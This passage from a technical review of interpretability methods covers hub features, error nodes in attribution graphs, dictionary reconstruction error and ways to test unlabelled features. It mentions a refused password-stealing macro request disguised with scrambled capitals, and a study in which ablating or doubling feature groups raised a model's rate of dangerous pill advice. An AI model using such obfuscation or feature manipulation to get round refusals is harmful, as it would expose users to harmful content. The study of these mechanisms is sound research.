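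d_ABC = 3μ / (√3·σ) = √3 · d

R = √3 · d / 3d = 0.58

The same calculation for pairs gives 0.71. Kendiukhov's values of 0.59 and 0.74 are close to what independent features would produce. The one group that mixes two pathways, DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, although redundancy within a pathway should make the ratio higher for mixed groups. This supports the simpler explanation, but real changes may be unequal or correlated, so the match could be partly a coincidence. Comparing the average changes without dividing by their spread would show which explanation is right.

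None of this establishes whether the hubs are essential. Kendiukhov chose the groups by pathway, not by number of connections. He suggests that Geneformer may be fragile to the removal of its 70 or so hubs together, but he doesn't report testing this.

### Essential proteins and their connections

Hubs in Geneformer are hubs in a model of cells, not in cells. Kendiukhov compared the edges with experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes in K562 cells. The edges correctly predicted whether another gene's activity would rise or fall 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and had almost no relation to the size of the change.

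In real cells, biologists can test whether a hub is essential by deleting its gene. *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001) used a map of 2,240 physical interactions between 1,870 yeast proteins. About 21% of proteins with five or fewer links were essential, meaning that the yeast died without them, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15 links. Only about 0.7% of the proteins, or roughly a dozen, had more than 15 links.

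Jeong and colleagues concluded that the most highly connected proteins are the most important for a cell's survival. The correlation has held up fairly well. Many later studies of yeast confirmed it, according to *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008). *Genomic Identification and Functional Characterization of Essential Genes in Caenorhabditis elegans* found that essential proteins in a worm also tend to have more partners. The review *Hub Protein Controversy* notes that researchers have not agreed on how many links a protein needs to count as a hub.

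The main dispute is about why hubs tend to be essential. One explanation is that they hold the network together. He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, argued instead that a few individual interactions are essential and that a protein with more interactions is more likely to have one of them. They estimated that about 3% of interactions in yeast are essential. If each interaction independently had a 3% chance, the probability that a protein with k links has at least one essential interaction would be

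1 − 0.97ᵏ

This is 14% for five links and 37% for 15, so hubs would be essential more often even if their position in the network did not matter.

Zotenko and colleagues also tested explanations based on network structure and found that the properties of protein networks did not support them. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, treated essentiality as a property of groups of proteins. They looked separately at a protein's links inside its own complex or biological process, because a protein may be essential as part of an essential group, however many links it has in total.

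Each explanation could also apply to Geneformer. A feature with 2,000 edges has more chances than one with 284 to affect something that matters to the output, so the number of connections could predict importance without causing it. If groups of features are essential, rather than individual ones, the right unit to ablate would be a set of features that share a function, like a supernode in an attribution graph.

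But the Geneformer study lacks the separate measure of importance that the yeast studies have. Jeong and colleagues counted links in one kind of experiment and deaths in another, while Kendiukhov's ablations provide only the links. To repeat the yeast comparison, he would need to measure how much each of the 4,065 ablations changes the model's predictions and check whether ablating the hubs changes them more.

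In the protein maps, a well-known protein may have many recorded links because biologists look for interactions more often among well-known genes. In Geneformer, by contrast, having a label can't have increased a feature's link count, because Kendiukhov applied the same test to every feature.

### Widely read representations in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) did compare broad connections with effects on behaviour, in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to thoughts a person can put into words, as opposed to the brain's automatic processing.

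To measure how strongly the rest of the model responds to these directions, the researchers passed each one through the next layer's MLP and compared the length of the output with that for random directions. In the middle layers, the output was about ten times as long. For directions written by individual neurons, it was about the same as for random ones. Responses to sparse autoencoder features varied, and were strongest for the features most closely aligned with the word directions. A separate analysis found that such directions connect to more neurons and have stronger connections.

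They also identified attention heads that copy these directions between positions especially strongly and accurately, and ablated the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they ablated random heads. But it reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09 in an experiment where researchers insert a concept into the model's activations and ask it to report what it notices. Ablating random heads did not reduce that rate.

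Removing the most active word directions themselves also affected some tasks much more than others. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero on questions that required it to reason through two steps without writing them down.

These results concern whole groups of directions and heads rather than individual hubs, and the directions have labels from the start because each belongs to a word. They still show that a widely connected representation can have little effect on most predictions but be crucial to a few. If the hubs in Geneformer are similar, a hub could have a small average effect on predicting genes even if the model's predictions for a particular kind of cell depend on it.

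## Error nodes and the activity a dictionary misses

An unlabelled hub in Geneformer at least has a known direction that an experimenter can ablate. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt whose graph has hardly any features to ablate. The prompt is a request for an Office macro that finds and steals passwords, written with scrambled letters and stray capitals, so that "passwords" becomes "pASWORdS". The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node. We therefore can't trace the refusal back to any part of the request, or tell whether the model had decoded the scrambled words.

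Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising. The prompt looks very different from typical text, so the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity on it poorly.

### Influence without inputs

Error nodes have no incoming edges because the local replacement model treats each error as a constant. If an error node has a high influence score, much of the explanation can't be traced back past that node, but the score doesn't show what the model was doing there.

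Very different failures can produce an error node. Suppose that in the original model, one MLP adds 4 to the input of a refusal feature. The graph could divide that 4 in several ways:

| What the dictionary gets wrong | Input from features | Input from the error | Error's share | Input if we remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no feature for the concept | 0 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| It overestimates a feature it does have | 6 | −2 | 25% | 6 |
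| It misses two concepts that cancel out | 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0% | 4 |

The error node represents something that drives the refusal only in the first row. In the second, it corrects an error in the dictionary's output, and the real cause is already in the graph as a feature. In the third, the dictionary misses two concepts that affect the refusal feature, but their effects cancel within the single error node, so its edge to that feature is zero.

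Error nodes are also much coarser than feature nodes. The 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a 20-token prompt gives 340 error nodes. The same prompt gives about 1,760 feature nodes, at an average of 88 per token. Each error node may combine many missing features. If ten missing features each had an influence of 0.03 and acted in parallel, the error node would score 0.3 and could outrank every feature in the graph.

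The lack of incoming edges is a design choice. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already built graphs from sparse autoencoder features and errors in which the errors do have inputs. It treats each error as something the model computes from earlier activity, and uses derivatives to estimate how much each earlier node affects the output through that error. The error would still be unreadable, but on the scrambled request this approach might let a researcher trace past it to particular words. However, the estimates only approximate the effect of a real change, because the derivatives pass through the model's nonlinear parts.

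### How much the largest dictionaries miss

In March 2025, the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though the Haiku dictionary had three times as many features. Larger dictionaries did better in both models. But Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features brought diminishing gains in the share of the graphs' influence that came from features rather than errors.

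*Cross-Layer TopK* gives newer figures, for Qwen3-8B-Base. It trained four cross-layer transcoders with about 1.2 million features each, which differ in how they choose the active ones:

| How the dictionary chooses active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| One budget for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 |
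| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| One budget per token, shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

These errors are larger than Anthropic's, but they come from a different model and much smaller dictionaries, so they don't show that the method has got worse. The table shows that reconstruction error only imperfectly predicts the influence of error nodes. The JumpReLU dictionary leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to the dictionary's larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

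Averages also hide large differences between layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained variance is about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. According to Ameisen and colleagues, features in the middle layers of their own models tend to be more abstract than those near the input or output. If the same is true of Qwen, errors are largest where researchers would most want to see intermediate steps.

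Closing the gap by adding features would take a very large dictionary. *Cross-Layer TopK* found that doubling the size of the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that rate held, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 90 million. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the fourfold range of sizes on which it is based.

### What the error consists of

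Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Leo Gao and others that the error of sparse autoencoders levels off above zero as the autoencoders grow. To find out what the remaining error consists of, they studied the errors of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

A dictionary always gives the same reconstruction for the same activation x, so the error depends only on x. Engels and colleagues asked how simple that dependence is. They fitted two linear predictors on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest:

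error ≈ B · x

|error|² ≈ a · x

The matrix B predicts the whole error vector, and the vector a predicts only its squared length, or norm. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm are linearly predictable. In the detailed results, B explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and a explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its norm, depending on the model, layer and dictionary.

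Missing features would produce this pattern. If a dictionary has no feature for Dutch painters, for example, and the model's direction for them is nearly perpendicular to those of the dictionary's existing features, a fixed matrix can pick out the missing part of x. The norm is predictable for a similar reason. Suppose two missing features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. If both are active, the error's squared norm is 3² + 4² = 25, which equals a · x for the vector a = 3d₁ + 4d₂. If only the first is active, both equal 9.

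The dictionaries make their reconstructions about 10% too short, but this does not fully explain the predicted error. An error caused only by shortening would point in the same direction as x, whereas the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has several components:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

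The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few features, such as noise. Introduced error comes from the dictionary's mistakes, such as giving a feature the wrong strength. The linearly predictable part of the error may consist mostly of the dense part and features missing from the dictionary, and the nonlinear remainder mostly of introduced error.

They tested this idea on artificial activations made from a dictionary's own features, so they knew what was missing. They hid some of the features and added known amounts of noise, either to the activation (as a dense part) or to its reconstruction (as introduced error). Their estimates of the two components correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on activations made from random directions, so it seems to depend on how a model's features are arranged.

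The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also behave somewhat differently in real models. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose error divides about equally into the two parts, and trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. The norm of the nonlinear part is harder to predict, too, which suggests that this part contains fewer missing features. The first two differences are consistent with this, but they are small and come from a single dictionary.

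Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear part matters to the model's predictions. They replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which raised the loss, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. If, for example, the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 and adding one part brings it down to 2.2, that part recovers half the increase. The share each part recovered was roughly proportional to its size, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more for its size. The nonlinear part therefore does affect the model's predictions, and some of an error node's influence may come from activity that doesn't correspond to any missing feature.

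These experiments used sparse autoencoders, mainly on the residual stream. In circuit tracing, an error node represents the part of an MLP's output that a transcoder misses. A transcoder has to approximate a computation as well as represent its result, so its errors could divide differently.

### Why larger dictionaries fail on the same contexts

Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a single constant. With a constant of 0.8, for example, squared errors of 100 and 20 on two tokens in the smaller dictionary would give predictions of 80 and 16 for the larger one. These predictions were accurate, though less so when the dictionaries differed more in size.

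They explain this using the same components of error. Adding features reduces only the error from missing features. If the dense part and the introduced error stay about the same, and already account for most of the error, a token that was hard to reconstruct remains hard. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat.

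The scrambled request may therefore remain difficult for a larger dictionary trained in the same way. But Engels and colleagues tested ordinary text, and a request full of misspellings may be difficult for a different reason. If it is difficult because the training text contained too little scrambled writing, adding more such writing could help even without more features.

Choosing the active features better doesn't remove the nonlinear part either. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but used a slower search to decide which should be active and how strongly. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

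Dictionary reconstructions from earlier components of the model predicted more of the error, between 6% and 10% of the total for the same layer of Gemma. An attribution graph could therefore trace part of an error node's content to earlier features, which would give the node some inputs, but most of the content would remain unexplained.

### Removing errors from a circuit

Marks and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on its errors. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

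They selected nodes by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other, and "nothing" means that every node has its average value. A circuit that preserves the full preference scores 1. Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes were enough for a score above 0.5, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because a single error node can carry a whole vector of information.

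They therefore repeated the test without the errors. Removing the residual stream errors severely damaged performance and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a different way of estimating each node's effect, found the same pattern.

The difference makes sense because an error in the residual stream can affect information from any earlier layer, while an error in an MLP's output affects only what that MLP adds. The severe result applies less directly to attribution graphs, whose error nodes come from MLPs. But small MLP errors can build up over many layers, as they do in the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues.

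The error nodes weren't enough to perform the task by themselves. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few nodes from the circuit, while leaving every error node in place. On this task, the model seems to need both the features and the activity that the dictionaries miss.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger model. Ablating the residual-stream errors in the circuit completely destroyed performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers fully recovered it. This suggests that the errors matter because they help activate those features. If so, researchers could describe the errors' effects without knowing what the errors contain.

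The post suggests that the errors may hold intermediate versions of features that the model builds over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only an unfinished part. An attempt to test this with a dictionary that covers several layers at once stalled during training. The repair could also have happened because the restored features are close enough to the output to carry nearly everything needed to choose the verb, in which case restoring them would repair almost any damage done earlier.

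### Are errors worse than random changes?

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction might harm the output only because any change of that size would. In a 2024 study cited by Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee tested this by comparing the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions of the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap was smaller for attention outputs, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7.

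Correlated errors could have explained the gap, since the dictionary might make the same mistake on every token while random changes average out. To test this, Gurnee also changed only one token at a time. The reconstruction still affected the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random change did.

Gurnee called the errors "pathological", but the comparison may mostly reflect how little a random change affects the next layer. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, a random vector has on average only about 3% of its length along any given direction. If the next layer responds mainly to one direction, a random change of length 10 moves the activation along it by about 0.3, while removing a missing feature of the same length could move it by the full 10. Even an ordinary missing feature would then look far more harmful than a random change.

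Later work supports this explanation. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the effect disappeared. Such a difference lies along directions the model uses. The errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size, as we would expect if they contain information the model uses.

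### Testing a single error node

None of these experiments shows what a particular error node does in an attribution graph. An experimenter could test this for the scrambled request by replacing the real MLP output at one layer and one word with the transcoder's estimate, which removes the error there, and then running the rest of the original model as usual. If the refusal features became much weaker, the refusal would depend on something in the error.

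Gurnee made this kind of replacement with sparse autoencoders in a single-token experiment, but measured the average effect on ordinary predictions. Marks and colleagues removed whole classes of errors at once. For the scrambled request, it would make sense to remove each word's errors both individually and together, because several layers may contain the same missing information.

The experimenter would also need to compare the error's effect with the effects of other vectors. A random vector of the same length would show how sensitive the model is to any disturbance at that point, and a difference between two real MLP outputs would be a more demanding baseline. If the error had no more effect than either, its high influence score would be poor evidence that its particular content matters.

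Removing only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error could then suggest whether a better dictionary would help. Engels and colleagues have done this for whole layers of sparse autoencoders, but not for a transcoder's error on a single prompt. If the refusal depended on the linear part, a missing feature would be a plausible cause. But a matrix fitted on ordinary text might divide the error wrongly on scrambled text, so the experimenter would first have to check it on similar prompts.

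The most direct test for a missing feature is to train a larger dictionary, or one on different text, and rebuild the graph. If the error node's influence moves to a new feature on the same word, ablating that feature should weaken the refusal about as much as removing the error did. The experimenter would have to check that the feature is new, because larger dictionaries also split existing features into narrower ones. A narrower feature may only represent more accurately the strength of something already in the graph.

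Researchers have run parts of this test. Ameisen and colleagues showed that larger dictionaries reduce the influence of errors on average, and Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the errors. Neither group traced one error node's influence to a new feature and then ablated that feature.

Researchers can also avoid error nodes by building the graph from the model's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph containing every MLP neuron has a replacement score of 1, because nothing has to be reconstructed. Such a graph could show which neurons on the scrambled words contribute to the refusal, though many of them would be hard to interpret. Human raters in a study by Marks and colleagues found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

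Neuron graphs may still be practical. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small, whereas Marks and colleagues needed 1,500 neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used neurons to trace signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B and found some that correspond to distress and apology. It used a language model to select the interpretable candidates, so the result shows that the circuit contains interpretable neurons, but not how much of the circuit they explain.

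## How an unlabelled feature can be tested for a function

A feature can have a high influence score even when nobody can work out what it responds to. It may have a function that isn't obvious from the text it is active on, or it may be an artifact of the dictionary's training. Researchers have already faced this question with one group of suspicious features.

### Dense features that looked like noise

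Training pushes a sparse autoencoder towards features that are active on few tokens, yet some features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers suspected that these dense features were artefacts, and some tried to remove them with an extra penalty in training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) investigated them, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

They found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features for a quantity that can go either way. If the residual stream has a component of +3 along some direction, one feature is active at 3. If the component is −2, the other is active at 2. One of the two is then active on most tokens, which would help explain why both are dense. To measure the pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each feature i the score

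s_i = max_j [cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)]

where e is a feature's encoder vector, d is its decoder vector, and j runs over all other features. Cosines of −0.96 and −0.97 give a score of 0.93. Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens.

Sun and colleagues then removed the directions of all the dense features from the activations in the model's last layer and trained a new dictionary on what remained. This dictionary learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary features, the new dictionary still learned many dense ones. The dense signals must therefore exist in the model's activations. This doesn't show that the model uses them, because a dictionary will also learn a strong signal that has no effect on the output.

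They sorted dense features into six kinds, using different evidence for each:

| Kind | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a particular text | Steering |
| Nullspace | How evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens | Ablation |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Decoder weights |
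| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Correlation |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Geometry |

Only the context-binding and nullspace features have support from interventions. Nullspace features point in directions that have almost no effect on the output of the final matrix, so they can hardly change any logit directly. But they can lengthen the residual stream, which makes normalisation divide everything by a larger number. If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2, halving both logits lowers the first token's probability from 88% to 73%. When Sun and colleagues removed some of these directions, the spread of the output probabilities changed much more than when they removed randomly chosen features. The effect shrank when they froze the normalisation, as this explanation predicts. Other nullspace features had hardly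 any effect.

An attribution graph also freezes normalisation, so it would assign almost no influence to a feature like this. Freezing normalisation in an experiment could hide the effect too.

Context-binding features can have a function even when they are hard to label. One pair of opposite features seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each feature, and another language model judged which feature's earlier passages the new text resembled. For several pairs, most of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction. For the 11 best pairs, 2% to 5% of cases were unclear to the judge when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A person looking for one meaning across many texts would probably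 find none. However, Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features represent a general property that is hard to describe. More than half of all dense features remain unexplained.

### Readable features in untrained models

A feature can also be easy to label without having a useful function. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each feature from the text that activated it most, then tested whether a language model could use the description to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active.

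In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were about as good for random weights as for trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

A random network still processes the same word in a consistent way, so a dictionary can find a feature for the word "which" even if the network has learned nothing about language. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A label for an abstract concept is therefore stronger evidence that the model has learned something than a label for a single word, although neither shows that the model uses the feature.

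### Describing a feature by its causes and effects

Another way to describe a feature is by what activates it and what it does to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this with an attribution profile, which consists of two vectors:

Attr_i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

Contrib_j = m · ∂L_j/∂m

Here m is the feature's activation, x_i is the embedding of input token i, and L_j is the logit of possible output j. The input vector has one number for each token in the prompt, and the output vector has one for each possible output. For the Dallas prompt, a feature might have a large input value for "Dallas" and a large output value for "Austin", even if no reader could find a pattern in the other texts that activate it.

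The method works for any unit in a circuit, but Arora and colleagues applied it to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain why a neuron was active. A researcher who looks only at the words near an activation could therefore miss its cause.

They group neurons automatically by comparing these profiles. If two neurons have an input similarity of a and an output similarity of b, their combined similarity is

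2ab / (a + b)

with negative values set to zero first. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72, but 0.9 and −0.6 give zero, so neurons that respond to the same words and push the output in opposite directions are unlikely to end up together. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods.

Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. Another language model uses each description to predict the profile, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic score is the best of 20 attempts, which favours the language model.

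Some interventions on the automatically formed groups had the effects expected from the groups' descriptions. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, but ablating most other groups had little effect on the answer.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how far such descriptions can be trusted. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes persuades Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Across variants of the prompt, they correlated each group's attribution with the rate of harmful replies. They then set the group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt:

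| Group's label | Correlation with harmful replies | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

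The groups with the two strongest correlations behaved as expected. But removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful replies, although its label and correlation both suggest removing it should make them more common. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. The profiles describe the model just before it starts its reply, so they may miss effects that develop as the reply continues. They also freeze attention patterns, as attribution graphs do.

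### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo describe features by testing them on new prompts. This is the method whose features for Texas and Austin redirected the model's answers about state capitals. A language model lists the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them. Fixed rules then classify each feature by its activity on these new prompts, as detecting one word, representing a broader concept, responding to a relationship, or promoting a particular output.

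For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is active on the word "is". On the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital", so Birardi and Paulo name it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". This name is based on the text that follows the active words. The same kind of evidence misled Ameisen and colleagues about their addition feature, so an intervention is still needed to confirm the name.

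The June 2026 revision of the study also runs the experiment that swaps one answer for another on three other kinds of factual question, without freezing attention. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements:

| Answer to replace | Concept groups, best attempt | Concept groups, one attempt | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 72.8 | 31.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
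| Author of a book | 77.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of a company | 41.7 | 23.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painter's first name | 18.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The concept groups had more chances to succeed than the features they are compared with. Their best attempt is the most successful of seven combinations of concepts, while the random result is the best of three sets and the most influential features had only one set. All three results used the same search over steering strengths. In the single attempt, which uses all the concepts at a standard strength, the concept groups do much worse, especially on authors.

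In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo sorted the most influential features by concept and tried the same seven combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features redirected the answer to Austin for 63%, 69% and 82% of the other states. Amplified as a single unsorted set, they did so for only 6%, 12% and 2%. Birardi and Paulo reject the earlier run as a baseline because it uses their labels. But it suggests that the most influential features did include useful ones, and that the poor results came from amplifying all of them at once.

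Suppressing an answer was much easier than replacing it. Random sets of features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the concept groups did on three of the four kinds of question. Without the random sets for comparison, the concept groups' suppression of answers could have looked like evidence for their labels.

The method's main limit for unlabelled features is that it tests only concepts somebody has thought to include. In the Dallas graph, it left 61% of the 1,182 features ungrouped. All the tests used one small model and two-step factual questions in English. The grouping rules failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French words to them.

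### Choosing features and controls

No study seems to have run a full test of influential, unlabelled features in a language model. Birardi and Paulo come closest, but they start from labelled groups. Other researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, and their results help show how a full test should work.

Researchers should choose features by their influence on many prompts, without seeing any labels. Otherwise, they are likely to pick features that fit an explanation they already have and miss cases like the unlabelled hubs in Geneformer. They should rank features separately for each kind of task, because an overall average favours general features. In the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, features with the same role in both carried about half the influence, although these two graphs are unusually similar. The prompts used to choose features can't also be used to test them,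 since some features will have scored highly on those prompts by luck.

Each chosen feature then needs control features from the same layer that are active about as often and add a vector of about the same length. Otherwise, a feature could seem special only because it is close to the output, is active on more of the test prompts, or makes a larger change when removed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to one token with five controls that had similar activations at the same positions. The single-token features had larger effects on the logits even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so activation size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) matched the lengths of decoder vectors to within 5%. Features whose weights pointed to a coherent set of words beat their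 controls in 88% to 100% of pairs.

A test of the influence score itself should use unlabelled features with low influence as controls. Adding labelled features with high influence would show whether a label makes any difference.

Before changing anything, the researchers should write down which output they expect to change, in which direction, and by how much, because a language model has so many possible outputs that almost any intervention will change some of them. Influence has no sign, so they have to base the prediction on the signed paths in the graph, which give the same kind of number as Contrib above.

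### Changing the features

The next step is to ablate and steer each feature in the original model. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the feature, while steering tests whether increasing the feature's activation can produce the predicted effect. Steering should keep the activation within the range the feature reaches on ordinary text.

Researchers should run both experiments first with attention frozen and then with it free to change. Freezing attention tests the graph's prediction fairly, and freeing it shows what the feature does in the whole model, including any self-repair. The nullspace features are a reason to let normalisation vary as well.

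A test should also ablate similar features together, in case the others compensate when only one is removed. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a model with logical operations built into its MLPs. Ablating a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words had almost no effect on predictions. Removing the direction for that distinction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length.

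Researchers could find similar features by comparing attribution profiles or by looking for features that are active together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) took the second approach. Its method worked less well with transcoders, because the model's outputs were "quite robust" to ablating the most active features.

Testing a group of features by ablation requires control groups of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average. A group can also be dispensable even when its features have effects individually. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features in GPT-2 that each helped the model predict a particular name. Ablating one lowered the name's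 lead by 0.67 logits and had almost no effect on prompts about other names. But with fifteen of them ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

The researchers should also test random directions. Because the tests on reconstruction error showed that these are a weak baseline, they should test differences between two real activations too. Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the dictionary has found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed random. These dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts, and a version whose directions were less strictly fixed matched or beat a fully trained dictionary.

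Checking that the effect is specific requires new prompts. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets a standard for features that might detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating random features does, and should leave the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.

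Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment with another dictionary and match features by their activity rather than their labels, which can differ between dictionaries. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found a feature for the typesetting command "operatorname" in two dictionaries. The feature was labelled "mathematical operators and functions" in one dictionary and "the string operatorname" in the other.

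### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that an unlabelled feature U has high influence when a model continues an unfinished list, such as "She packed a torch, a map". The model has to choose between "and" and another comma. According to the graph, U adds 0.8 to the lead of "and" over the comma, so the researchers predict that ablating U will reduce the lead by 0.8. V and W are two features with similar output effects. On 100 new lists, where the lead is normally 2.0, the researchers get these results (all the numbers in this example are invented):

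| Change to the model | Change in the lead of "and" |
|---|---|
| Ablate U, attention frozen | −0.7 |
| Ablate U, attention free | −0.9 |
| Double U, attention free | +0.8 |
| Ablate each of 99 matched controls | −0.1 on average, −0.4 at most |
| Remove a random direction | −0.02 |
| Remove the difference between two real activations | −0.2 |
| Ablate V and W | −0.3 |
| Ablate U, V and W | −2.0 |
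| Ablate three matched controls | −0.3 on average |
| Ablate the closest match to U in another dictionary | −0.8 |

On ordinary text without lists, ablating U changes the predictions no more than ablating a control does.

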